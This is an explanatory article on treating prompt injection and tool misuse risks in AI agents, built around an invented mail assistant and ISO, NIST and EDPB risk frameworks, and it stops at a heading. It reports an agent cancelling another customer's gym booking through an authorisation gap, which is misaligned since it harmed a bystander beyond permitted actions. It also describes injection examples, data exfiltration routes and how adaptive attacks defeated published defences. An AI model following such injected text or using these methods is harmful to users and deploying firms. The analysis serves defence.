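# Treating the risk of prompt injection and tool misuse in AI agents: avoiding, reducing, sharing and accepting it

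## Prompt injection, tool misuse and the four ways to treat a risk

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps by calling tools. A tool is any software that the model can operate, such as a database search, a mail program or a payment system. Tools let an agent finish a job that a chatbot could only describe, but they also create a security problem. Much of the text that an agent processes comes from outsiders, who can write text that makes it use its tools against the people who run it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. An agent can also do damage with its tools when nobody has attacked it. The term "tool misuse" covers both cases and means any harmful or unauthorised use of a tool that the agent was given.

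No known defence reliably stops prompt injection. An organisation that wants to use an agent therefore has to treat prompt injection like fire or fraud, as a risk it can manage but not eliminate. Risk managers distinguish four responses: avoid the risk, reduce it, share it with someone else, or accept it. Risk treatment means choosing among these responses and carrying out the choice.

### How an agent works

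*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), an expert report for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), describes how language models process text as tokens. Software splits the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, and converts each one into a number. The model then generates text by predicting one token at a time, based on the tokens already in the sequence.

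An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that runs it. The program assembles a sequence of text from the owner's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the user's request and whatever text the agent has fetched so far. The model then continues the sequence. If the continuation is a tool call, which is a request for other software to act, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the sequence and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer. The model only produces text, and other software carries out the requested actions, such as sending an email or moving money.

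In an invented example, a firm sells household goods online and uses an AI agent to run its customer mailbox. This mail assistant can read customers' messages, look up their records (name, address, past orders, payments), send replies from the firm's address, and issue refunds. An employee wrote its standing instructions, which tell it to answer politely, check the order and refund goods that arrived damaged.

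A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The program places the instructions and the message in one sequence, and the model produces a call to look up the order. The program queries the records and appends what it finds. The model then produces a call to refund the price of the lamp, and the program pays the refund. Finally, the model writes a reply and the program sends it, without a person having looked at any of these steps.

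The customer wrote part of the sequence that led to the refund. That is harmless here, and the assistant could not answer customers if it ignored what they wrote, but relying on their text also makes prompt injection possible.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the system. In indirect injection, the text is in content the agent reads while working, so the attacker needs no access to the agent.

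*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model follows the line as an instruction, although the recruiter supplied the CV only as material to judge. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* describes a similar attack through a web page, where a prompt hidden in a script could induce a visiting agent to reveal its user's personal data. OpenClaw, the popular agent program that the article discusses, also stored credentials unencrypted, so a successful injection could have stolen those too.

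An attacker could send the mail assistant a complaint about a lamp, with a second paragraph in white letters on a white background. In that paragraph, the attacker writes that the firm's policy has changed and that the assistant must look up a certain other customer and include her address in the reply. The program adds the hidden paragraph to the sequence with the rest of the message. If the model follows the instruction, the assistant looks up the customer's record and sends out her address, using permissions that the firm gave it for good reasons.

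This counts as indirect injection because the firm uses the assistant and the customer only writes to the firm. If the firm had put the same model behind a chat window on its website, the customer would be the user and the same paragraph would be direct injection. This distinction matters less for security than whether the text is untrusted content, meaning any text that someone other than the agent's owner or user could have written or altered.

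Untrusted content reaches the assistant through attachments and customer records as well as emails. The records contain outsiders' text because customers fill in their own names, addresses and delivery notes. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can influence it or take something from it. The assistant's attack surface includes the reply and refund tools, because data and money leave the firm through them.

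### Misuse without an attacker

In the best-known recent case of tool misuse, a man asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. Without any hostile text to prompt it, the assistant reportedly made changes in the booking system that let it reserve classes beyond the permitted period, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, relayed this report by ABC News, the national broadcaster, in a notice of 11 August (ASD, 2026).

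NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, which also draws on ABC's report, adds that the man, named only as Andrew, was trying out OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude. He was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to the agent's reply, which Schneier (2026) quotes from the ABC report in *AI Genie in the Wild*, the booking software did not check authorisation when someone cancelled another person's reservation. The agent had tested this on the person in first place, and the cancellation had gone through, moving Andrew up to third. He asked the agent to undo the change, but it could not put the person back.

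ASD classes the behaviour as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user meant. Andrew's request was loose, since moving from fourth place to first meant passing three people and he had not said which ways of doing so were out of bounds. The gym's software was also at fault. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that it had no safeguard against one user cancelling another's place. A polite human assistant would probably have stopped after discovering this gap, but the agent used it.

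The evidence for the case is thin. Every account traces to one ABC report, which rests largely on what the user said and on his agent's messages. The user works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, the maker of the booking software declined to discuss security matters, and the retellings differ on whether the agent booked weeks or months ahead. Commenters on Schneier's post doubted the story for some of these reasons. ASD attributes the facts to ABC and does not claim to have checked them. The case still helps clarify the definition because the mechanism is simple. An agent with general web access and a vague goal made a request that the website should have refused but accepted.

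The mail assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its instructions stress customer satisfaction, and a customer complains three times about one late parcel. The assistant might refund the order three times. A filter for malicious text wouldn't catch this, because the messages contain none. A limit of one refund per order would prevent the extra refunds, whether they came from the assistant's mistake or an attack.

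### Why prompt injection has no fix like the one for SQL injection

David C, technical director for platforms research at the NCSC, wrote his post to correct a comparison he thinks is dangerous. He hears from security professionals who see prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection, a flaw the industry knows how to fix.

It begins with what the two flaws have in common. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A careless web shop looks up a customer by pasting the name a visitor types into a line of SQL. A visitor who types a name gets one record, but one who types a well-chosen fragment of SQL changes what the query means, and the database may return every record it holds. The shop supplied data, and the database executed it as an instruction. The same thing seems to happen in the CV example.

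Parameterised queries are the cure for SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's input separately, as a value for the gap. The database never interprets that value as part of the command, whatever it contains. As David C explains, this works because a database already handles instructions and data differently.

A language model makes no such distinction. It takes in one sequence of tokens and only predicts the next one. Developers can put markers around the customer's message to label it as data, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has only a learned tendency to respect them. The command has no slot where the program could put the message to ensure that it is always treated as a value.

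David C describes several defences that researchers are working on. Some try to detect injection attempts. Others train models to prioritise the developer's instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction, or mark for the model which part is data. He sees all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not inherently have one. They can make attacks harder. Lists of forbidden phrases are weaker, because an attacker can keep rewording the same demand.

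He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was, and that it belongs to a different class of flaw, called the confused deputy. The deputy is a program with more privileges than its users, and it is confused when a user gets it to use those privileges for something the user isn't allowed to do. For example, a print service might be able to open every file on an office server. An employee who isn't allowed to read the payroll could then read it by having the service print it. Programmers can fix this by making the service check the user's permissions before it opens a file.

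The mail assistant is also a deputy, because it is allowed to read every customer's record and the customers are not. The repair is difficult here because the assistant has to infer who wants what from a single run of text that contains both the firm's words and the customer's. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". Anyone designing a system around one should assume that an attacker can get it to call any tool it has, and should judge the possible damage by the worst the attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

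He mentions a simple design rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Applied strictly to the mail assistant, the rule would let it look up only the sender's own order. It would also take away the refund tool, since customers cannot issue their own refunds. The rule is sound, but it would remove much of what the firm bought the assistant to do.

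David C's premises explain well why no parameterised query exists for a language model. They don't show how often attacks work, which requires measuring attack success rates. They also describe current models and do not prove that nobody could build one with a separate channel for instructions. In most places he writes that there is a good chance the problem will never go away, but in one place he writes that the risk cannot be mitigated. His premises support only the more cautious claim. His conclusion also covers only the model. The program around it is ordinary software and can enforce hard rules on tool calls, so he recommends putting the main effort into safeguards that do not depend on a language model.

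He worries about timing because of the history of SQL injection. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010. By then, databases were a core part of many websites, and few of those sites had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults. Firms are now building language models into most of their applications, and he expects a similar wave of attacks if they don't take prompt injection into account.

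### Risk, controls and what remains

If the flaw will stay, the firm has to decide how much of it to live with, and for that it needs a definition of risk. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization's general standard, also known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, defines risk more concretely as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. For agents, the harmful effects are the ones that matter, and NIST's definition is easier to work with because it requires the event to be specified. For the mail assistant, the event here is a harmful tool call that the program carries out. If the model follows an injected paragraph but the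 program refuses the resulting call, the event has not occurred.

A control is a measure that changes a risk, such as a permission limit or an approval step. ISO also counts measures that only keep a risk at its current level, and notes that a control may not have the effect its designers assumed. A filter, for example, may fail because attackers can easily reword a demand to get past it.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment, a definition that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework takes from an ISO vocabulary. Another part of the framework, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), defines it as the sum of all unmitigated risks. The two definitions can lead to different results. In a made-up example, 100 injected messages a year would each cause a wrongful refund, and an approval step stops 90 of them. Under the first definition, the residual risk is the ten wrongful refunds that still go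 through. Under the second, a manager could classify wrongful refunds as "mitigated" and record no residual risk. The first definition is therefore safer for a flaw that controls can reduce but not eliminate.

Whether ten wrongful refunds are too many depends on the firm's risk criteria, the limits it sets in advance for judging a risk acceptable. ISO asks organisations to specify how much and what type of risk they may take, and to keep reviewing those criteria. NIST uses the term risk tolerance and lets each organisation set its own level. Barberá adds that the limits must respect the law, including the EU's data protection rules. Our firm might accept losing a few hundred euros a month to mistaken refunds, but it could not simply decide to tolerate sending customers' addresses to strangers.

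### Four treatments in three lists

The three documents agree on the outline of risk treatment and differ in detail.

| Treatment | ISO | NIST | Barberá |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Not starting or continuing the activity; removing the risk source | Avoiding | Eliminating the risk by addressing its root cause |
| Reduce | Changing the likelihood; changing the consequences | Mitigating | Lowering the probability or the severity |
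| Share | Sharing, for example through contracts or insurance | Transferring | Shifting responsibility, for example through insurance or outsourcing |
| Accept | Retaining the risk by informed decision | Accepting | Taking no action because the risk is within the criteria |
| (no counterpart) | Taking or increasing the risk to pursue an opportunity | | |

ISO lists seven options, while the others list four. One of the seven, taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity, has no equivalent in the other lists, but it fits fairly well what a firm does when it first connects a model to its payment system. NIST names its four options without defining them.

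The lists differ most on avoidance. For ISO, avoiding a risk means giving up the activity that causes it, and removing the source is a separate option. Barberá defines avoidance as removing the root cause. If David C is right, the root cause of prompt injection lies in how language models work, so a firm cannot remove it and keep the model. The firm can still remove the untrusted text, or the tool that makes the text dangerous. Taking the refund tool away from the mail assistant avoids the risk of wrongful refunds but not the risk of leaked records. Avoidance here therefore covers both removing a single capability and dropping the agent, which the NCSC post recommends where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

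"Share" is a better word than "transfer" because an insurer can repay the firm for a leak, but the customer's address is still exposed and the firm is still responsible for the leak.

Accepting a risk requires a decision. ISO refers to retaining a risk "by informed decision", and Barberá refers to criteria that the risk meets, so a firm that never considered prompt injection through email has not accepted that risk in either sense. Some national definitions of risk treatment leave out acceptance. Fraunhofer's *Risk Treatment*, which collects official definitions, quotes a Czech one that defines treatment as a process that modifies a risk, which accepting it does not do. The gym case raises a harder problem, because the person who lost a place on the waiting list had not accepted any risk.

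Barberá has the organisation select one option for each risk, while ISO lets it combine several, which fits agents better. For the same risk, the firm could cap refunds, insure against larger losses and accept the small ones.

When David C writes that a risk cannot be mitigated, he means that it cannot be eliminated, but Barberá uses "mitigate" to mean lowering a risk's probability or severity. A reader who applies Barberá's meaning to David C's post could think he considers controls useless, though most of the post is advice on controls. Using "reduce" for Barberá's meaning avoids the confusion.

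Barberá's report does not necessarily reflect the EDPB's official position. NIST is revising its framework, and the ISO (2018) standard has been marked "to be revised" since October 2024. These revisions are unlikely to change the four basic options, because the options are old and common.

### Confirmation and monitoring as forms of reduction

Confirmation and monitoring come up in nearly every discussion of agents. With confirmation, a person must approve a proposed action before the program carries it out. With monitoring, people or software watch what the agent does and step in when something looks wrong. ASD recommends both when it advises keeping a human in the loop to review, approve and monitor an agent's actions. Of the four treatments, both controls count as reducing risk, but they act on different parts of it.

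Confirmation mainly reduces the likelihood of harm. The reviewer sees a call after the model proposes it and before the program executes it, so rejecting a harmful call prevents the harm. If the reviewer approves a wrongful refund of 400 euros, the firm still loses 400 euros. Confirmation also doesn't make the model less susceptible to prompt injection, and its value depends entirely on the reviewer noticing harmful calls.

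Monitoring mainly limits the consequences of a failure. If the firm sees in its logs that the assistant has paid the same customer three times, it can block a fourth payment and perhaps recover the earlier ones. This only works for harm that grows over time or can be reversed. Stopping a run of refunds after ten minutes instead of ten days saves most of the money, but a reply containing another customer's address does its damage as soon as it arrives. Similarly, the gym agent told its user that it had cancelled the place, but it could not restore it.

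The division is not exact. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack over several attempts, and that failed tool calls can reveal them early. A firm that spots the failures and blocks the sender has lowered the likelihood of a successful attack. Monitoring software can also hold back a suspicious call before it runs, as a reviewer would. It is useful to classify any such control by when it acts, because it can only limit the damage once the program has executed the call.

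"Monitoring" has a second meaning in the risk literature. ISO uses "monitoring and review" to mean checking whether the organisation's treatments still work, which is a different task from watching the agent. The mail assistant needs both. Someone has to notice a strange refund when it happens, and someone has to check every few months whether the person who approves refunds still reads them.

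## Estimating how likely an attack is to succeed and how much it could cost

Before the firm can set limits for the mail assistant, it needs to know how many harmful tool calls to expect in a year and how bad each could be. For attacks, the expected number of harmful calls is the number of injected messages that arrive multiplied by the share that succeed. If 40 such messages arrive in a year and 5% succeed, the firm should expect two harmful calls. Multiplying that number by the average cost of a harmful call gives the expected loss. Researchers have measured how often attacks succeed far more closely than how often they arrive, and most of their evidence on arrival comes from web pages rather than mail.

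### How often injections arrive

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on the public web. Its researchers used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages, mostly from static English-language sites. They first searched for typical phrases, such as a demand to ignore instructions. Most of the matching pages were articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had Google's model Gemini judge whether the suspicious text fit the rest of the page, and people then checked the results.

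Most of the genuine injections were fairly harmless. Some were pranks, such as hidden text telling visiting assistants to change their tone. Businesses planted instructions telling assistants to recommend them over competitors, and one site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, and several would have deleted the files on a user's machine. Google thought these were mostly experiments or pranks by individual site owners and were unlikely to work.

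The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish a total, so this figure cannot show how common these attacks are. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a search for known phrases misses attacks that use new ones.

According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues scanned 1.2 billion web addresses for their paper *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) and found about 15,300 injected texts, or roughly one for every 78,000 addresses. About 70% of the texts were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, such as comments and metadata.

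Check Point, a security company, also has figures from its software for detecting malicious prompts sent to AI systems. Between March and May 2026, detections of long malicious texts rose about fivefold and approached 1% of everything the software observed, while detections of short ones stayed broadly stable. Check Point Research sees this as a sign that indirect injection is becoming a practical threat, because long texts are typical of the documents and web pages that agents read.

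That interpretation is plausible, but the figure counts alarms. Some may be false, as Google's trouble with security articles shows, and others may be real injections that failed. Check Point notes that prompts in general grew longer as agents became more common, which could explain part of the rise. The company also sells protection against these attacks.

The rates of one page in 78,000 and one prompt in 100 don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Khodayari and colleagues counted texts on web pages, many of which no agent may ever read, while Check Point counted texts being sent to a model. Neither rate applies to the mail assistant. An attacker who plants text on a website has to wait for an agent to visit, but anyone can write to a shop's customer address as often as they like. The firm would learn more by counting suspicious messages in its own mailbox, though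 it will only count the ones it recognises.

A low count of attacks today is also weak evidence that the count will be low next year. Google expects attackers to weigh costs against benefits, and argues that more capable agents are more valuable targets and that automation makes attacks cheaper. The deploying firm's decisions also affect the likelihood of attack, because a mailbox agent that can pay refunds is more worth attacking than one that can only answer questions.

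### How training and filters lower the success rate

The attack success rate is the share of injections reaching the agent that achieve the attacker's goal. Two common defences lower this rate without changing what the agent is allowed to do.

One way to reduce the risk is for the developer to train the model on examples of documents that contain injected instructions, so that it is more likely to ignore those instructions and continue the user's task. The firm gets this protection when it buys access to the model and can do little to change it.

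The other is an input filter, a separate and usually smaller model that scores each incoming text before the agent reads it. If the score is above a threshold, the program blocks the text. Firms can add a filter to any agent, but they have to choose the threshold. A strict filter on the mail assistant would also block messages from honest customers, because "forget your policy and refund me now" is normal for an angry person to write.

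Training and filters both depend on examples of earlier attacks. They work well against attacks that resemble those examples, so a test that reuses known attacks will make them look more effective than they are against new kinds of attack.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this protection remains under adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted for the particular defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero.

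All their attacks followed the same loop, in which the attacker proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, keeps those that came closest to working and writes new variants. The researchers ran this loop in four ways. The first used the model's internal gradients to choose better tokens, and the second trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write attacks. The third was an evolutionary search in which a language model suggested the mutations, and the fourth was a public competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to work.

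Ten of the 12 defences target prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Over 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injection examples | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injection examples | 96% |
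| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter texts with a separate classifier | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters texts with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text disrupts a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents with tools, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. The other two defences target jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. They did no better, as attacks succeeded 98% of the time against one and 100% against the other.

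Attackers can adapt to a defence such as MELON, which runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the user's request cannot have caused it, so MELON treats it as a sign of injected text. The attack that beat MELON included a line telling the model to ignore the malicious instructions if it was only summarising the file. The harmful call then appeared only in the normal run, so MELON found no match and did not detect the attack.

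The filters failed for the simpler reason that malicious text can look like routine office procedure. One text that got past them described a new company policy requiring staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. A classifier that flagged it would also have to flag a lot of real office procedure. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem.

People were the most successful attackers. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded in each.

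These percentages measure how often an attack worked after a long search. The researchers gave themselves plenty of computing power and fed the filters' confidence scores back to the search, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take. An attacker writing to the mail assistant sees only its replies, and every failed attempt leaves a message in the firm's mailbox. The chance that the next malicious email works is therefore not 95%. The study does show that a success rate near zero on a fixed list of attacks is almost no evidence of how a defence would fare against a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks, which on Google's evidence make up most of the injections on the web.

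### The rates developers published in 2026

Developers test their own models and publish the results in system cards, documents that accompany a model's release. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. In a test of indirect injection, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%, and those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 30.4% of the time against GPT-5.6 Terra, 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.5% against Muse Spark, which had the lowest rate of any model from a company other than Anthropic.

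According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the test has 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces, with 1,130 attacks. Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. It replaced an older test on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score.

OpenAI added its own results to the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a success rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks on Sol that OpenAI generated with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Attacks hidden in content that an agent reads succeeded more often, at 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

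Of the three models, all from the same company, Luna is the most resistant in OpenAI's test and the least resistant in the one Anthropic reported. Because the two tests rank the models differently, rates from one are not comparable with rates from the other.

Attack success rates also vary for a single model, depending on the environment it operates in. The technology news site VentureBeat, citing the system card for Opus 4.6, reported that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, while 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface.

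Several things vary between these tests:

- The attacks may come from an old list, or an attacker may have tuned them to the model.
- Attackers may get one attempt or 200.
- The agent may be reading a file, a web page or a picture of a screen.
- The developer may have switched its additional safeguards on or off.
- Any unwanted action may count as a success, or only the one the attacker wanted.

Developers publish different amounts of detail about prompt injection. A later comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection results for four kinds of agent work, while OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 had a single score for known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

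Attacks can still pose a risk even if none succeed in testing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If we treat those scenarios as independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at a 95% confidence level. The result also covers only the attacks that Anthropic tried.

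Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 against the same attacks, so the improvement is still meaningful, and a firm choosing a model should take it into account. Schneier thinks developers are getting much better at blocking prompt injection in specific cases, even though nobody can prevent it in general.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attacker who fails can send another email. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that 1 − *p* is the chance that it fails. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one success is whatever is left:

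1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 5% and 20 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the attacker has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance passes 50% at the 14th attempt. With *p* at 0.2%, it takes 347 attempts to pass 50%, which is a real improvement, but an attacker can still easily send that many emails with a script.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. We can check this assumption because several developers' results include success rates for both a single attempt and many attempts. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from the cards already discussed.

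| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

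The formula overestimates attackers' success in every row, probably because a published rate is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. Suppose that attacks succeed 10% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 5%, so the formula predicts success in 64% of scenarios after 20 attempts. Attackers would actually succeed in 88% of the vulnerable scenarios and none of the others, or 44% overall, and more attempts could never raise the total above 50%.

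An average across scenarios can understate the risk to a firm that runs one agent with one set of instructions and tools. If the mail assistant belongs to the vulnerable half, its risk after 20 attempts is 88%, well above what the formula gives for the published average. The firm can only find out whether it does by having someone attack its own system.

The assumption that attempts are independent can also fail in the attacker's favour, because someone who learns from each failure has a better chance next time. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each further attempt adds one percentage point. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 90%, while the formula with a constant 1% gives 18%. Nasr and colleagues' attacks worked by this kind of learning, which is why a defence that stopped 99% of a fixed list of attacks could fail against more than 95%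 of theirs.

Successful attacks can also come in clusters, because a text that works once on the mail assistant will probably work again, and on other firms' assistants that use the same model. An estimate of two wrongful refunds a year could therefore mean none for several years and then a dozen in one afternoon.

### How the agent's access limits the damage

A success rate measures only how often an attack works. How much harm a successful attack does depends on what the agent can access. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) worked this out in *MATRA* for OpenClaw, the agent program from the gym case.

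The method works backwards from the harm. The analyst lists everything of value in the system and rates how bad it would be if someone leaked, altered or blocked access to it. For each bad outcome, the analyst draws an attack tree with the outcome at the top, the objectives an attacker must achieve below it, and the possible routes to each objective at the bottom. The likelihood of achieving an objective depends on its easiest route, since attackers will take that one. The attacker has to achieve every objective, so the hardest one determines how likely the outcome is.

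The case study is invented and resembles our mail assistant. A developer runs an online booking platform and lets OpenClaw answer its support mail. The agent can also run commands on the developer's computer and query the live customer database. A malicious customer sends an email with hidden instructions in an attachment, hoping to obtain other customers' records. The attack succeeds only if the model follows the instructions and the data leaves the system. Van hamme and colleagues rated both steps highly likely and the impact high, which gives a risk of 9, the top of their scale.

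They then ran the agent's commands in a sandbox, a closed environment with no network access. The risk stayed at 9 because the agent's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox. The agent could still email the records, or put them in the web address of an image. The developer's chat program would load the image automatically, which would send the records to the attacker.

The risk fell to 3 only when they added a list of permitted email recipients and a step that removes suspicious links from the agent's messages. The likelihood that the model follows the hidden instructions stayed high throughout, because the agent has to read customers' emails. All of the improvement came from restricting what the agent could do once it followed those instructions.

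The list of recipients has a gap, though, because the attacker in a support mailbox is a customer, and the agent has to be able to reply to customers. If the list includes them, the agent can send the attacker someone else's record in an ordinary reply, with no link to remove. The rating of 3 seems too optimistic for that route.

The numbers are also expert judgements on a coarse scale, as Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge, so a fall from 9 to 3 doesn't mean that the risk has fallen by two-thirds. The scores also depend on which impact rating is used. In another scenario, with no attacker, the developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings and it writes a database command that cancels the paid ones as well. Van hamme and colleagues scored this 6, using their impact rating for deliberate corruption of the database. Their lower rating for accidental corruption gives a 4 on the same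 matrix.

Whatever the exact scores, in the worst case the mail assistant can disclose every customer record it can look up and pay out every refund the payment system will accept. A better model might reduce the attack success rate from 5% to 0.2%, but the worst case would stay the same until the firm changed the assistant's permissions.

### The probability and severity matrix

Many organisations combine likelihood and consequence in a matrix. Barberá sets one out in detail for privacy risks, with four levels on each side.

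The assessor finds the probability level by scoring seven criteria from 1 to 4 and averaging the scores. The criteria are how often people use the system, how sensitive its setting is, how often similar systems have failed, how stable outside conditions are, how robust the system is, how good its data are and how skilled its human overseers are. An average of up to 1.5 is Unlikely, up to 2.5 is Low, up to 3.5 is High, and anything above that is Very High.

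One risk is that the mail assistant sends one customer's address to another customer. The assistant runs all day, which scores 4. The firm might give 3 each for past failures, robustness and oversight, and 2 for each of the other three factors. The seven scores total 19 and average 2.7, so the probability is High.

For severity, the assessor scores eleven criteria and can average them in the same way, but seven of them are "stoppers", and the highest score among these overrides the average. The stoppers are the nature of the right affected, the sensitivity of the data, the vulnerability of the people concerned, the purpose of the processing, the number of people affected, whether the harm can be reversed and how long it lasts. The other four criteria, such as how suddenly the harm occurs, only count towards the average.

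The two levels then give the risk. Each row below is a level of severity, and each column a level of probability:

| Severity | Unlikely | Low | High | Very High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very limited | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Limited | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Significant | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| Very significant | Very high | Very high | Very high | Very high |

Most of the severity scores for the leaked address would be low, because the leak involves one person and one address. The average might be about 2, or Limited, which would make the risk High. But the disclosure can't be undone. If the firm scores reversibility at 4 for that reason, the severity becomes Very significant and the risk Very high, whatever the other ten scores are.

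This rule is useful because an average can hide a severe harm. If the email came from a violent former partner the customer is hiding from, the leak could get her killed, but ones and twos in the other scores would pull the average down. But hardly any disclosure can be undone, so applying the rule strictly puts most data leaks in the bottom row, where one leaked address ranks the same as 100,000. The firm would have to look at the individual scores to decide which leaks to deal with first.

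The probability calculation has no such override, which is a weakness for prompt injection. An agent with no safeguards could score 4 for robustness and 1 for everything else. Its average would be 1.4, which counts as Unlikely, a level Barberá defines as no evidence of the risk ever materialising. She lets assessors give some criteria more weight, which would help, but only if they know to do this for robustness.

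### Does a fixed probability make sense against someone who adapts?

A matrix like this works well for fire, because past fires are a reasonable guide to future ones. Past attacks are a weaker guide, because an attacker may study the defence, wait until the agent gains a useful tool and try again with different text. A score based on past failures will stay low until the first successful attack becomes known, and other attackers may hear of it at the same time.

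The probability and severity of an attack are also linked. If the firm gives the assistant a refund tool, the possible damage increases and more people have a reason to attack. An assessor who scores the two separately may update only the severity.

A fixed level still makes sense for some of the assistant's risks. The chance that it refunds a late parcel three times by mistake should stay fairly stable until someone changes the model, the instructions or the tools. The same is true of crude injections sent to thousands of addresses, because the senders are not adapting to this firm. The firm can count both and update the figures every few months.

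An estimate of how likely a determined attacker is to succeed means little unless the assessor also states how many attempts it covers and what the attacker knows about the defence. "Low" could be right for one email from a stranger but badly wrong for 300 emails from someone who has studied the assistant's replies. When the possible harm is severe, it is safer to assume that the attack will eventually succeed, as David C advises, and to base the decision on the damage. The bottom row of Barberá's matrix has the same effect, because the risk there is Very high at every level of probability.

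## Avoiding the risk by not deploying the agent or removing a capability

Avoiding a risk means making a kind of loss impossible, while reducing it makes the loss rarer or smaller. The firm can tell which of these a measure does by assuming that the model does exactly what an attacker wants and checking whether the loss could still happen. If the mail assistant has no refund tool, no money will move however often the model requests a refund of 400 euros, because the program has nothing to run. If the assistant keeps the tool and the firm relies on a filter that stops 99 out of 100 malicious emails, the risk is only reduced, because the email that gets through can still trigger the refund.

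Whether a limit avoids a risk or only reduces it depends on how the firm describes the loss. A 50-euro cap on refunds makes a wrongful refund of 400 euros impossible, but it only limits the size of wrongful refunds in general. The firm should name the loss before it chooses the treatment, because otherwise almost any limit could count as avoidance.

### Three degrees of avoidance

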